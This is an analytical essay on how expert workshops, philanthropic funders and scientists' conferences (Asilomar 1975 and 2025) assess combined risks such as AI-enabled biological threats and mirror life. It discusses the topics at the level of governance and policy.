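University centres can study a question for years without a client waiting for advice. *Deterrence by Resilience* (2026), from Harvard's Belfer Center, maps the threats from biology as it converges with other technologies. Universities can also employ people who criticise their own field. Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp criticised the way scholars study existential risk in *Democratising Risk* (2021) while working at two of the institutions that had made the subject respectable, Cremer at the Future of Humanity Institute in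 Oxford and Kemp at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge.

Think tanks work more closely with the people who make policy. The Nuclear Threat Initiative has run five exercises with the Munich Security Conference in which senior people from government, industry and civil society examine a biological threat (NTI, 2025). The Center for Global Security Research at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a US weapons laboratory, has a similar advantage. Its March 2026 workshop on converging technologies brought together people from policy, the military, universities and technical work (*Biosecurity 2026*, 2026).

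A philanthropy can pay for discussion of a danger before any government or business takes an interest. Adam Day, of the UN University's policy research centre, said that regulators often give technologies serious attention only after markets have come to depend on them. He was speaking at an event covered in *Science Diplomacy Week 2026 Day 1* (2026) by GESDA, a Geneva foundation that tries to prepare diplomats for new science. Mirror organisms have no market, and a philanthropic fund has helped to organise much of the discussion about them.

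AI companies have inside knowledge of their models and can change them, for example by restricting a feature, whereas outside critics can only recommend such changes. A meeting announced in the Atlantic Council's *Pandora's prompt* had speakers from OpenAI and Anthropic on a panel about how AI systems might help someone develop a biological weapon, what safety tests had found and how to manage information hazards.

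Companies also consult outsiders on terms the companies set. At the GESDA event, Anna Koivuniemi of Google DeepMind said that the company had asked fifty scientists for their views before it released the results of AlphaFold, its system for predicting the shapes of proteins. DeepMind chose the question and decided what to do with the answers, so the exercise was closer to expert advice than to deliberation.

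### Two meetings on AI and biology

Experts often discuss AI and biology at invitation-only meetings that last a day or two. The Federation of American Scientists, a think tank founded by atomic scientists in 1945, held one with the Future of Life Institute and describes it in *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (2026). In *Building Resilience Against Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Biological Threats*, Attal-Juncqua, Tarangelo and colleagues (2026) summarise another, which the research organisation RAND ran with Helena, a group that works on global problems. RAND's *Biosecurity governance across uncertain artificial intelligence futures* describes an earlier, similar workshop that RAND held with the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) during the 2025 AI summit in Paris.

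| | Paris, February 2025 | Washington, June 2025 | Washington, January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conveners | RAND and NTI | Federation of American Scientists and Future of Life Institute | RAND and Helena |
| Participants | About 25, from government, industry and research | More than 50, from universities, industry and government | 22, including AI researchers, industry leaders, biosecurity experts and ethicists |
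| Preparation and format | Questionnaires, then three sessions | Three background papers, then a roundtable | Small teams over two days |
| Main task | Agree on thresholds, research and ways to collaborate | Assess the risks and find ways to reduce them | Design safeguards |

The Federation's guests included staff of Senator Chuck Schumer and Representative Chrissy Houlahan, and officials from a national commission on biotechnology. The organisers asked how AI and biosecurity specialists define and assess risk, and where progress in the two fields could open new routes to misuse or accidents. They also asked what people could still do to reduce the risks while the United States and China compete.

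Participants broadly agreed that general-purpose models may reduce the knowledge a beginner needs, and that specialised design tools may increase what an expert can attempt. They also agreed that testing lags behind the models, and one person pointed out that research shaping policy in 2025 had appeared in 2024 and used models created in 2022. Participants recommended several layers of defence, including limits on the models, checks on orders for synthetic DNA, and preparation for outbreaks that occur anyway. As an example of how such defences can fail, the Federation cites BioWatch, an American system for detecting biological attacks on cities, which lost people's trust after harmless natural microbes repeatedly set it off.

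Participants mainly disagreed about how far on-screen help improves people's ability in a laboratory. Some thought design tools could shorten the cycle of experiments. Others replied that the need for hands-on skill, unpredictable results and poor data still limit what people can do. The later trial with 153 novices supports the second view, at least for beginners using models from mid-2025.

In its account of the day, the Federation attributes views to "some", "several" or "many" participants without giving numbers, so a reader can't tell whether three people had doubts or twenty. Its staff drew five policy options from the discussion and their own later analysis, and they say that participants don't necessarily endorse them. A congressional aide could use the options as a list of ideas, but not as evidence that experts agree.

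RAND and Helena gave their participants a more practical job. Each team took one part of the chain that leads from an AI model to biological harm, such as the model's abilities, weaknesses in supply chains or gaps in regulation. The teams then proposed safeguards and worked out what each would depend on, how it could fail and who would have to act. Few panel discussions demand that much detail. But people asked to design safeguards have little reason to ask whether the danger justifies them. In their summary, Attal-Juncqua and colleagues mention trade-offs between the proposals but no disagreement about the size of the danger.

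The participants in Paris, who came from advanced industrial economies, wanted to replace broad scenarios with measurable signs. RAND reports that they favoured "if–then" rules, under which evidence that a hazard has reached a set threshold triggers a safeguard. Nordmann had complained about people who treat the "if" as already true, and these rules require someone to check it first.

Experts hold similar meetings about AI and nuclear weapons. In 2018 and 2019 the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute ran workshops on the subject for Europe, East Asia and South Asia. Holding one in each region made sense because India and Pakistan, as neighbours, would have much less warning of an attack than the United States or Russia. Participants in such meetings have to rely on public information because governments keep the details of their command systems secret. In 2026 the Doomsday Clock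 board was still urging the American, Russian and Chinese governments to discuss guidelines on AI in nuclear command.

### Who pays for research and who pays for warnings

Public agencies supported much of the early work on mirror biology. GESDA names the US National Science Foundation, the National Natural Science Foundation of China and the European Commission. It associates the more recent effort to warn of the field's risks with philanthropies and networks linked to existential risk research and to longtermism, the view that people today should give great weight to the far future.

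This division of labour follows from ordinary incentives. Science agencies reward researchers for discovering or making something, and few scientists apply for a grant to show that their own field should stop short of its goal. A philanthropy that looks for neglected catastrophic risks has an incentive to find them.

The Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund shows how quickly a philanthropist can act. James Wagstaff joined the grantmaker Open Philanthropy in 2022, left in 2024 to set up and lead the fund, and returned in January 2026, according to Coefficient Giving's *James Wagstaff*. By then, Open Philanthropy had changed its name to Coefficient Giving (Coefficient Giving, 2025).

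The fund now has a part in many of the discussions about mirror life:

- It has coordinated conferences with the Institut Pasteur, the University of Manchester and the National University of Singapore, as the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will any major international non-governmental research funders implement specific policies* records.
- Alongside a grant from the US National Institutes of Health, it supported a meeting of more than 125 people that two American universities hosted, described in the University of Kent's *A New Social Compact to Grapple with Mirror Life* (2025).
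- It provides the secretariat for a policy working group at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington think tank.
- It is a planned collaborator in the study described in RAND's *Mirror life research trajectories*.

Not all of the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund's money comes from people worried about the far future. The Sloan Foundation, a long-established supporter of science, lists a grant to the fund in *Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund*. Founders Pledge, which represents entrepreneurs who promise part of their wealth to charity, includes the fund in *High-Impact Grantees Funded by Our Community*.

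Having one small organisation involved in so many meetings saves time, and its staff can pass on what each group has learned. But if the staff have overlooked an argument, participants in Paris, Manchester and Washington may all overlook it too.

Conveners can also build an answer into the question. Carnegie asks its working group for ways to prevent the creation of mirror life. Within that task, members can argue about the means but cannot conclude that prevention is unnecessary. At the American universities' meeting, participants discussed how governance could develop alongside the science rather than whether anyone should ever do the work. Neither group was asked to choose between prevention and continued research.

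The warnings could still be right, since whether a mirror bacterium could evade an immune system does not depend on who paid for the conference. Funders have more influence over which dangers get a conference, and the public has little say in that. In Exame's *Altman, Zuckerberg e Bezos* (2026), a Brazilian account of an article in Nature, the political scientist Rob Reich points out that philanthropies do not answer to the public as government bodies do. The same article notes that private funders have more freedom to support long-term and risky projects.

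A funder can also influence a meeting by supplying the background reading. The Future of Life Institute paid for the Federation's roundtable, and Hamza Chaudhry, who leads the institute's work on AI and national security, wrote the background paper on how to frame the risks. His paper was fair. It cited tests in which language models had given little or no help with planning an attack, and warned against both complacency and exaggeration. Even so, participants read the funder's description of the problem before they heard anyone else's.

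### Whether too few people define existential risk

The ETC Group had asked who would own the converging technologies, and Cremer and Kemp asked who decides what counts as an existential catastrophe. They traced the most influential definition to the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, who calls a risk existential if it threatens to end intelligent life that began on Earth or to permanently and drastically destroy its potential for desirable development. He counts never reaching "technological maturity", roughly the greatest productivity and control over nature that anyone could achieve, as a failure. By that standard, a billion years of fair and sustainable life with little new technology would be an existential catastrophe, as would extinction in a nuclear war.

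Cremer and Kemp call this outlook the "techno-utopian approach" and find three beliefs behind it. Transhumanists see value in moving beyond present human biology. Total utilitarians want the largest possible sum of well-being, so they count an additional happy person as an improvement. Strong longtermists hold that, in some situations, people should choose whatever has the best effect on the distant future. Few people are likely to hold all three beliefs. In a survey that Cremer and Kemp cite, only 23.6% of philosophers favoured consequentialism, the family of theories that includes utilitarianism.

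The field was also small and depended on a few donors. Most of its scholars worked in Oxford, Cambridge or the San Francisco Bay Area, often with money from technology billionaires. By December 2021 Open Philanthropy had given $196 million for work on risks from AI, about twice the $99 million it had given for biosecurity and pandemic preparedness.

These values could affect how a panel treats a combined risk. Cremer and Kemp noticed that scholars of existential risk were often willing to stop dangerous research in biology but rarely suggested stopping AI. They suggested this was because advanced AI, unlike experiments that make viruses more dangerous, is central to the future these scholars hope for. A panel with that bias might restrict the biologists but not the AI developers. The pattern has weakened since, and in 2023 the Future of Life Institute itself called for a pause in training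 the most powerful AI models.

Cremer and Kemp want a wider range of people in the field and want assemblies of ordinary citizens to examine its policy proposals. One of their reasons is that voters could block extreme remedies, such as the worldwide surveillance that Bostrom has discussed as a protection against dangerous inventions. They also argue that diverse groups make better judgements, relying on a mathematical model by the economists Lu Hong and Scott Page in which a varied group of problem-solvers can do better than a group of the best individuals.

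One reply is that these scholars are exploring ideas, not making decisions. Cremer and Kemp answer that the ideas have already reached a British prime minister and appeared in a report by the UN Secretary-General. Another reply, which Cremer and Kemp largely accept, is that nearly everyone wants to avoid extinction, whatever they think about life in the distant future.

The second reply is strong for the risks discussed here. Someone who gives no weight to people in the year 3000 still has good reason to prevent a pandemic that would kill ten million people next year. A convener who defines catastrophe by the number of deaths therefore avoids much of the criticism.

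The case for choosing experts is based on the kind of question a panel has to answer. Most people cannot judge whether an AI model's advice about a virus is correct, and checking it in a large open meeting could expose dangerous details. Hong and Page's result is also weaker support for citizens' assemblies than it seems. The problem-solvers in their model all agree on what counts as a better answer and differ only in how they look for it, whereas Cremer and Kemp want to include people who disagree about what a good future is. In 2014 the mathematician Abigail Thompson argued that the mathematics does not support the general claim that diversity beats ability.

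But technical expertise is not enough to decide how much to give up for safety. A chemist can estimate whether banning some mirror molecules would delay a new medicine, but has no special authority to decide whether the delay is worthwhile. Cremer and Kemp want to separate the study of how catastrophes happen from the ethical question of which futures are desirable. A convener could follow that division by having specialists judge the danger and a much broader group judge the remedies.

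### Choosing the participants

Besides specialists in each technology, the convener needs people who work where the technologies meet. For AI and biology, this might be someone who screens DNA orders or manages a robotic laboratory. The convener should also invite specialists in whatever the danger would harm. A 2019 meeting on mirror bacteria lacked some of the disciplines needed to recognise the threat. The group was probably poorly chosen if its conclusion depends on a claim that nobody present is qualified to challenge.

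Which regions should take part depends on who could cause the harm, who would suffer it and who could prevent it. Four of the five policy options from the Federation's roundtable are for the US government or Congress. That is reasonable for a meeting in Washington, but a pathogen would spread to other countries. At the GESDA event, an audience member asked how the rest of the world could hold countries to account if only twelve had the resources for mirror biology and they agreed the limits among themselves. Two panellists cited the treaty that protects the ozone layer, which they thought had lasted partly because so many countries benefited from it. Conveners should be concerned if their recommendations require action from countries whose experts had not heard of them before the report was published.

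Conflicts of interest are hard to avoid because the people who know most about a technology often earn their living from it. Excluding AI companies would deprive a panel of evidence about models that nobody outside has tested. Their staff can instead present evidence and answer questions, then leave before the others write the conclusions. Philanthropies have interests too, since a grantmaker that has spent years on a danger may be reluctant to accept that it is small. A funder should not write the only background paper. If none of the recommendations would burden the funder or the participants, the convener should ask whether someone excluded any that would.

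Even if invited, a lone sceptic among twenty worried specialists may stay quiet, particularly if one of the others decides on research grants. It helps to invite at least two people who think the danger is exaggerated and two who think the proposed safeguards are too weak, and to let them include a minority view in the report. The organisers of the Paris workshop sent out questionnaires beforehand. Asking the same questions again anonymously at the end would show how many people had changed their minds and in which direction. If a report on a contested danger mentions only agreement, the convener probably invited people who already agreed or gave the others no safe way to object.

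## Holding a scientists' conference, with Asilomar 1975 and 2025 as examples

A scientists' conference brings people who work on a technology together for a few days, usually to produce a text that most of them will accept. The deadline is useful because researchers who might otherwise argue in journals for years have to decide by the last morning what they are willing to do. But organisers who need a result tend to drop the subjects that would take longest to debate.

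The best-known example took place in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. About 140 scientists met to decide how to work safely with recombinant DNA, made by joining DNA from different species, and produced one set of rules. In February 2025 more than 300 people met there to discuss a much wider range of biotechnology, including its combination with AI, and produced 27 separate statements.

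### The moratorium before the meeting

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that can cause cancer into *E. coli*, a common gut bacterium. Distillations' *An Absolute Good?* (2025) describes how Robert Pollack, a cancer researcher, heard about the plan from Berg's student Janet Mertz. Pollack worried that the bacteria might carry cancer-causing DNA into people. Berg was indignant but dropped that part of the work.

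In January 1973 Berg and Pollack held a smaller meeting at Asilomar about laboratory hazards. According to *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, Francis Black of Yale warned at the meeting that safety precautions would reduce the number of grants and delay the control of cancer, and said that researchers should accept some risk.

Later that year two other Californian scientists, Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, made the technique much easier. Researchers began telephoning Berg for materials, and he found that many had not thought about the hazards of the experiments they described. In July 1974 he and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to postpone experiments that might produce antibiotic-resistant, toxic or cancer-causing organisms. Laboratories around the world complied. The National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation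 of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981* describes this as the first time that scientists in any discipline voluntarily halted experiments in a new field.

The 1975 conference was effective in large part because of the moratorium. Berg's letter promised a meeting early the next year, so anyone who wanted to resume the paused experiments had a reason to attend and reach an agreement. Because only a handful of laboratories could do these experiments, the organisers could invite many of the people whose behaviour mattered.

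### Who came in 1975 and what they left out

Berg chaired the organising committee. Most participants were molecular biologists, and they came from more than a dozen countries, including the Soviet Union. Some journalists, a few lawyers and researchers from companies such as Merck and General Electric also attended. Matthew Cobb, a historian of genetics who attended the 2025 meeting, notes in *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will* (2025) that few women took part in 1975, nearly everyone was white, and nobody came from China or the global South. Bossu, who writes for Inf'OGM, a French site critical of genetic engineering, adds in *The Asilomar 2025 conference, a pipe dream* (2025) that the 1975 organisers invited no philosophers or social scientists.

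The organisers left biological weapons off the agenda because they thought the Biological Weapons Convention had dealt with them. The convention took effect on 26 March 1975, a month after the meeting (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2025, *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences*). By then the Soviet Union had begun its secret weapons programme, and Cobb writes that members of the Soviet delegation at Asilomar were involved in it. The rules the participants drew up dealt with accidents. A session on weapons might have led them to think about deliberate misuse too, although it would hardly have exposed the Soviet delegates.

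The participants also said little about money. Stanford and the University of California, San Francisco, had applied for a patent on the technique in 1974, and Berg was horrified to learn of it a few weeks before the conference. Cobb thinks that if the news had come out in time, the scientists' attempt to regulate themselves would have looked like a way to get rich quickly.

The largest omission was the question of whether anyone should use the technique to alter human beings. *Shifting Values and Shifting Risks*, a history of the debate in Germany and the United States, shows that scientists and journalists were already arguing publicly about human genetic engineering in the early 1970s. Berg had invited Richard Roblin, who had written about gene therapy, to the 1973 meeting. So the organisers knew about the question when they set it aside. GMWatch (2025), a site that campaigns against genetically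 modified food, quotes the historian Charles Weiner as saying that the 1975 meeting concentrated on "the means, not the ends".

### How the participants reached agreement

After several days of technical talks, the participants still could not agree which experiments were dangerous or who would be to blame if someone got hurt. James Watson, who helped discover the structure of DNA, had signed Berg's letter but now regretted it. He complained loudly that nobody could measure the risks.

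On the last night, the lawyers explained that scientists could be personally liable for an accident. Berg later recalled that they "put the fear of God into the audience". Alex Capron, a law professor, also challenged the scientists' authority to make the decision. "This group is not competent to judge the risk-benefit ratio of experiments," he told them, and he argued that society had to make that judgement.

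The lawyers' talk of liability probably changed what the participants wanted. Until then, a scientist who disliked regulation could hope the meeting would fail and everyone would go back to work. Afterwards, the same scientist could see the value of an agreed standard, because following it would make them easier to defend in court.

Berg gave another explanation in 2008, which Bossu quotes. He thought the debate turned when someone suggested grading the experiments by risk and applying stricter precautions to the more dangerous ones. The two explanations are compatible, because people whom the lawyers had given a reason to agree still needed a proposal they could accept. A biologist who thought it harmless to put frog genes into bacteria could accept light precautions for that experiment and much stricter ones for putting cancer genes into a human virus.

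The organisers stayed up writing and presented their recommendations the next morning. They divided experiments into four tiers, each with its own containment level. *Biosafety and Biosecurity in Containment* gives the two underlying principles: researchers should plan containment as part of the experiment, and its strength should match the estimated risk as closely as possible. Containment could be physical, such as a sealed laboratory, or biological, such as using organisms too weak to survive outside the laboratory. The organisers also asked scientists to keep reviewing the rules and to relax or tighten them as evidence came in. Nearly everyone accepted the document.

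The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) already had an advisory committee on recombinant DNA, which adopted the statement as interim rules the next day. The NIH issued its full guidelines on 23 June 1976, sixteen months after the conference. Laboratories had a strong reason to comply because the NIH paid for most of this research in the United States.

### Was 1975 a model of self-governance?

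In his opening speech at the 2025 summit, Luis Campos, a Rice University historian and the summit's lead organiser, described three competing stories about the 1975 conference (Cernea Clark, 2025, *A Scientific Reckoning Returns*). In the first, scientists governed themselves responsibly. In the second, they needlessly alarmed the public and disrupted good research. In the third, a small elite protected its own interests by preventing outside regulation.

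As in the first story, the scientists stopped exciting work before any accident had happened and before any government made them. But they also feared that federal regulation would be harsher than their own rules, the lawyers frightened them, and the NIH could attach conditions to its grants. In *Taking responsibility*, Hurlbut (2025) argues that the meeting's legacy lies in its approach to self-regulation rather than in its specific rules. People who copy only the gathering of scientists leave out the outside pressures that did much to make that approach work.

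The scientists also failed to settle the public debate. The city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, set up its own review in 1976, and by 1978 members of Congress had introduced 16 bills to regulate the research. Berg, who spent much of 1977 opposing such laws, told a senator that the experience had become "nightmarish and disastrous".

Watson took the second view and called the moratorium a silly emotional response. In favour of his view, researchers have since used recombinant DNA for decades, and people with diabetes depend on insulin made by engineered microbes. But nobody in 1974 could have known that outcome, and the general pause lasted about seven months, a modest delay while researchers worked out basic precautions.

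The third story draws on a complaint that the molecular biologist Robert Sinsheimer made in the same year as the conference. He said that the participants had not explicitly considered the wider social or ethical implications of their work, including that it might lead to engineering plants, animals and eventually people. He was right about that. It is less clear that the scientists should have tried to answer those questions, since 140 molecular biologists had no special authority to decide how far people should redesign one another. But they could have asked another body to consider the questions before research resumed. Instead, they answered the narrow safety question within days, and research went ahead before the wider questions were addressed.

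### The 2025 summit and its entreaties

Rice University, Stanford and the Science History Institute convened "The Spirit of Asilomar and the Future of Biotechnology" from 23 to 26 February 2025, and tried to avoid the narrowness of the 1975 meeting. Participants came from six continents and included social scientists, policymakers, campaigners, artists and members of Indigenous peoples. About one in five were younger researchers invited as "next-generation leaders".

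Working groups met in parallel on five themes. The first was research on pathogens and biological weapons, a subject left out in 1975. The second was AI and biotechnology. The third was synthetic cells, including mirror life. Synthetic cells are cell-like systems that scientists build from biological and artificial parts. The other two groups considered releasing engineered organisms outside the laboratory, and how to shape the future of biotechnology and share its benefits.

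With so many subjects, participants soon realised they could not agree even on one position paper for each theme. They drafted nearly 30 statements and called them "entreaties", meaning earnest requests for consideration, so that people could sign one without agreeing with every word. According to Rice University's *Biotechnology governance entreaties released, echoing legacy of 1975 recombinant DNA guidelines*, drafting, revision and endorsement took another three months. Each entreaty needed named support from at least 10% of participants, or about 30 people. The organisers published 27 entreaties.

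This rule preserved minority ideas, but it counted only supporters, so the organisers could in principle have published an entreaty that 30 people signed and the other 270 disliked. Two of the entreaties, on using biotechnology in conservation, mostly set out the arguments on each side. An official who wants to know what the participants agreed on therefore has to look at what each entreaty asks for and how many people signed it.

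The entreaty on AI is among the most detailed. In the summary by Bromberg, in *3.1 Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Biotechnology*, AI promises to speed up biological discovery greatly but may also increase the risk of accidents and help people to develop weapons. Yana Bromberg led the drafting with Michael Imperiale and Russ Altman. They and their co-authors offered proposals for several stages of the work:

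- Developers would build safeguards into new applications, partly so that investigators could trace harmful outputs.
- Companies that make DNA and other biological molecules would screen orders for dangerous designs, including new ones created with AI, and keep confidential records of orders.
- Developers would sort AI models into "data access levels" according to risk, in the way that laboratories have biosafety levels.
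- Governments would bring their rules closer together, so that gaps between countries do not undermine them.

They called these "considerations for action" and admitted that many such safeguards still need to be developed or properly tested. Participants had a recent example of the difficulty in Evo 2, an AI model trained on genetic sequences. Its developers had left out data on viruses that infect humans, but within a month of publication a user had put such data back and shared the altered model online.

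The mirror-life entreaty is firmer. Its signatories want governance to prevent anyone from creating mirror life, Zadeh reports in *The Doomsday Organism*. By April 2025, 96 experts from more than 20 countries had endorsed it, about three times the number required.

### Why mirror life was easier to agree on

The participants could oppose mirror life without giving up much, and no company had a product to defend. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace points out that mirror bacteria seem to offer few substantial benefits, and that several scientists who once hoped to make them now oppose the idea. About five weeks after the summit, scientists who had warned about the danger said in a presentation, the National Academies' *Mirror life* (2025), that few researchers were working towards a mirror bacterium and that curiosity was a main motive.

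Many participants, by contrast, were already using AI or hoped to. In *The new "Spirit of Asilomar"* (2025), Naomi Kosmehl of the campaign group Save Our Seeds writes that some participants dismissed AI as hype, others used it but worried that criminals would misuse their tools, and a few opposed any regulation. Kosmehl also reports that only two of the four planned working groups on AI met. People who disagree about whether a danger exists can support more testing and better screening, but they will struggle to agree on what to stop.

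The participants also had a simpler decision to make about mirror life than about AI. Nobody has made a mirror organism, so they could recommend against making one. AI models already exist, and the same model may help one person design a medicine and another plan something harmful. A rule about such models has to specify who may use them, for what purpose and with which checks.

Much of the persuasion about mirror life also happened before the summit. In December 2024, 38 scientists had published a warning and a 299-page technical report, so participants could examine a finished argument. Two of the 38 helped run the summit, Drew Endy as an organiser and David Relman as co-chair of the theme on pathogens and weapons. Their involvement made the summit a less independent test of the conclusion than the number of endorsements suggests, though it doesn't make the conclusion wrong. The University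 of Kent's account of a workshop in October 2025 still describes deep uncertainty among experts about the risks.

The participants could agree to condemn biological weapons, which hardly anyone at such a meeting would defend. They scarcely discussed "gain-of-function" research, in which virologists alter viruses to learn how dangerous they might become, although the organisers had drawn attention to it. Cobb suggests that this was because the summit focused on technological applications and the research has no commercial use. Another likely reason is that scientists disagree about its value for preventing pandemics. According to one entreaty, however, researchers should define "red lines" around experiments whose risks far outweigh their benefits. It is easier to agree on that principle than on which experiments it rules out.

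Mirror life may produce the same kind of disagreement. The scientists behind the warning also want funders not to support work on key enabling technologies, but some of that work may have other uses. Chemists who don't want to build a mirror bacterium could still object to losing a method they need.

### What the participants criticised

Several participants complained about the technical language. Abugu (2025), one of the younger researchers, wrote that scientific jargon confuses people and affects who gets to ask questions and whose worries count. Margaret Karembu, who directs ISAAA AfriCenter, a Kenyan organisation that promotes agricultural biotechnology, reported that simpler language was one of her working group's three main recommendations. Combined risks make this problem worse, because computer scientists and biologists may not understand each other's terms either.

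Karembu also described herself as one of the few Africans at the summit. Kosmehl wrote that participants from the global South took no part in organising or structuring the working groups, and that most people there had trained and worked in the American biotechnology sector. Karembu chaired a session on communication, so participants from the global South had some influence, but she had less power than the people who decided to hold the session.

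The sharpest criticism concerned trust in insiders. By the second day of the summit, campaigners, academics and scientists had signed an open statement disputing the democratic legitimacy of any conclusions the summit might reach (GMWatch, *Civil society groups warn new Asilomar conference*, 2025). Kosmehl thought that many participants saw danger only in "bad actors" outside the room and treated public distrust as a public relations problem. She recalled that one group first proposed safety levels for releasing engineered organisms, but by the last day was considering a name without the word "safety", to reflect the benefits too.

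Cobb gives a more favourable account, writing that participants spent several hours on how to measure the environmental risks of such releases after learning that the US Environmental Protection Agency had no framework for doing so. Both accounts may be accurate, since the groups met in parallel and nobody could attend them all. In *On Trust* (Kong, 2025), another participant recalls hoping for joint statements on weapons and mirror life, and leaving convinced that the field needed trust most.

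Campos said the organisers assembled the group partly to address criticisms of the 1975 conference. They invited more than twice as many people, made room for dissent and included opponents of some of the technologies. Cobb says the organisers saw the unresolved disagreements as a starting point for later debate. Jonathan Silberg, a biologist at Rice, acknowledged that the slow progress frustrated some participants, but he saw the summit as the first leg of a relay race.

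Those answers deal fairly well with the complaint about who attended, but less well with the complaint about control, since the organisers still chose the themes and issued the invitations. A conference also depends on others to act on its recommendations. In 1975 the NIH committee was ready to act the next day, whereas the 2025 entreaties went into a university archive for governments, funders and scientists to use if they wished.

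### When a conference suits a combined risk

A short conference is most useful when only a few people can do the dangerous work and most of them can attend. They also need a specific choice to make, such as which experiments to postpone, and an organisation with money or legal powers ready to act on their decision. Research aimed at creating a mirror bacterium nearly meets these conditions, because few groups could attempt it and the main funders could agree not to pay for it.

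AI combined with biology is harder for a conference to address because, as the Evo 2 example shows, a stranger can remove a safeguard that the developers of an open model agreed on. A conference would have a better chance with the companies that make synthetic DNA, because they are far fewer than the users of AI models and can refuse an order. Its organisers should invite AI specialists to explain what the screening software might miss, but the companies would need to approve the final text.

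Like the biologists of 1975, the developers of the most powerful AI models are few in number, but they compete with one another. Companies also pay for most of the work themselves, so no funder has the influence that the NIH had over recombinant DNA research. The Future of Life Institute's 2017 conference at Asilomar produced a list of principles for AI, but no agency could make following them a condition of most developers' funding.

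A conference is a poor way to discuss the risks of AI in nuclear command, because the officers who run those systems can't discuss them openly or sign a public text without their governments' approval. Private meetings like Pugwash suit them better.

Conference organisers should find an organisation willing to receive the result before they send invitations, and circulate the evidence weeks before the meeting. They should also ask participants to vote for or against each recommendation and publish both totals. The 2025 organisers could have done this during the three months of online drafting. Readers would then know whether the AI proposals, which had 30 supporters, were opposed by a few participants or by a majority.

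## Testing a claimed danger, with mirror life as the example

Before the 2025 summit, 38 scientists published their case against creating mirror life. Their claim was hard to test because nobody has made a mirror organism, and making one could cause the disaster they feared. They had to rely on argument and on experiments with individual mirror molecules.

### How the experts missed the danger

In February 2019, about 30 synthetic biologists and ethicists met for four days in northern Virginia to suggest ambitious projects for the US National Science Foundation. Ornes (2026), in *No one’s sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all*, reports that mirror bacteria became a leading candidate. Participants hoped to learn how cells work and how life began, and to use the microbes to make new drugs. A team including Kate Adamala, a synthetic biologist at the University of Minnesota, then won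 grants of around $4 million to pursue the idea, according to Zadeh.

John Glass, who builds synthetic cells at the J. Craig Venter Institute, later said that there had been no immunologist or infectious disease specialist in the room. Chemists also did not know how far biologists had got with building cells, and biologists did not know how large the chemists' mirror molecules had become, so a mirror bacterium seemed more remote than it was.

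Others had already published warnings. In *Opening remarks*, James Smith (2025), who now leads the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, quotes a 1992 letter to *Science* warning that mirror life would be immune to attack from normal life. A 2010 article in *Wired* raised the concern that mirror life would lack predators. But David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford, recalls that the argument seemed almost purely theoretical at the time. Nobody was responsible for revisiting it as the technology improved.

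*Building Decision Points Into Research's Slipperiest Slopes* (Evans, Callender and colleagues, 2025) describes two synthetic biologists, a philosopher and two ethicists who had met roughly every three months for several years to discuss the ethics of mirror molecules. They had not specifically considered whether anyone should make mirror bacteria until the two biologists joined the larger group in 2024. Ethicists usually depend on scientists to tell them what could go wrong, so including ethicists does not make up for leaving out an immunologist.

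### From a private worry to a 299-page report

Open Philanthropy began collecting research on catastrophic biological risks in about 2016, and someone on its biosecurity team suggested looking at mirror life. In 2019 it began funding Kevin Esvelt of the MIT Media Lab to study biosecurity, including mirror life. Esvelt was known for his work on gene drives, which spread a genetic change through a whole population, and for arguing that scientists should limit their use. He grew more worried about mirror organisms as he read about how microbes grow, what eats them and how immune systems detect them.

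Esvelt was not an expert in most of these fields. In February 2022 he explained his reasoning to Relman over dinner near Washington, hoping Relman would find a mistake. Relman could not, so he took the argument to ecologists, immunologists and other microbiologists he knew. It contained something new to each of them, and none could reassure him.

Relman then worked with Jack Szostak, a Nobel prize-winning scientist at the University of Chicago, and a growing group that included Adamala. Their inquiry became more formal in late 2023 and early 2024, when they asked specialists to disprove the hypothesis that mirror cells, if built, would pose an existential threat.

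Timothy Hand, an immunologist at the University of Pittsburgh, was not worried at first. The body can make antibodies against any shape, so he did not see why a mirror-image shape should matter. But before the body makes antibodies, immune cells have to detect the microbe, swallow it, cut up its proteins and display the pieces, and many of the molecules involved fit only one of the two mirror-image forms. Hand realised that a mirror bacterium might never set off those early steps. Glass also changed his mind, after Relman and James Wagstaff of Open Philanthropy explained the arguments on both sides to him.

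Szostak and Glass co-chaired the resulting working group, whose 38 members came from ten countries. Adamala, Agashe and colleagues (2024), in *Confronting risks of mirror life*, summarised the group's conclusions in Science that December, and many of the same people wrote the longer technical report. The argument depends on five claims:

1. Researchers could plausibly build a mirror bacterium within 10 to 30 years.
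2. Immune systems in people, animals and plants would probably respond to it weakly.
3. It could find enough food outside the laboratory, while escaping many of the viruses and other predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check.
4. Containment could fail, and nobody could deploy medicines or other defences widely enough to stop the spread.
5. The benefits of making it are small, because chemists can produce useful mirror molecules in other ways.

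"Confronting risks of mirror life" could not rule out lethal infections in a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans, though it did not claim to have shown that disaster would follow. It concluded that nobody should create a mirror organism unless compelling evidence emerged that it would not be extraordinarily dangerous. Most of its authors had started out sceptical, and some had hoped to make mirror bacteria themselves. In 2025, two of them wrote in Think Global Health that, to the best of their knowledge, all research with that goal had stopped.

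### Why the group tried to refute the claim

People who want a consensus look for something everyone can accept, as the Asilomar organisers did with their graded rules in 1975. This is a sensible way to write rules but a poor way to find out whether a danger is real, because people can agree on wording and still disagree about the facts.

Critics can test the mirror-life argument by looking for one good reason to reject it, because the worst outcome requires several things to be true together. An immunologist who showed that healthy bodies clear mirror bacteria would rule out most of the direct threat to people. An ecologist who showed that the bacteria starve in soil and seawater would rule out much of the threat to other organisms. A sound experiment by either would be stronger evidence than 38 signatures, and neither would need to master the whole argument.

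Several members of the group had built their careers on mirror molecules or synthetic cells, so they had good reason to hope the argument contained an error. Their failure to find one is stronger evidence than agreement among people who had always opposed the work. But the author list includes only people who accepted the conclusion. Readers also need to know how many of the specialists the organisers consulted remained unconvinced, and why.

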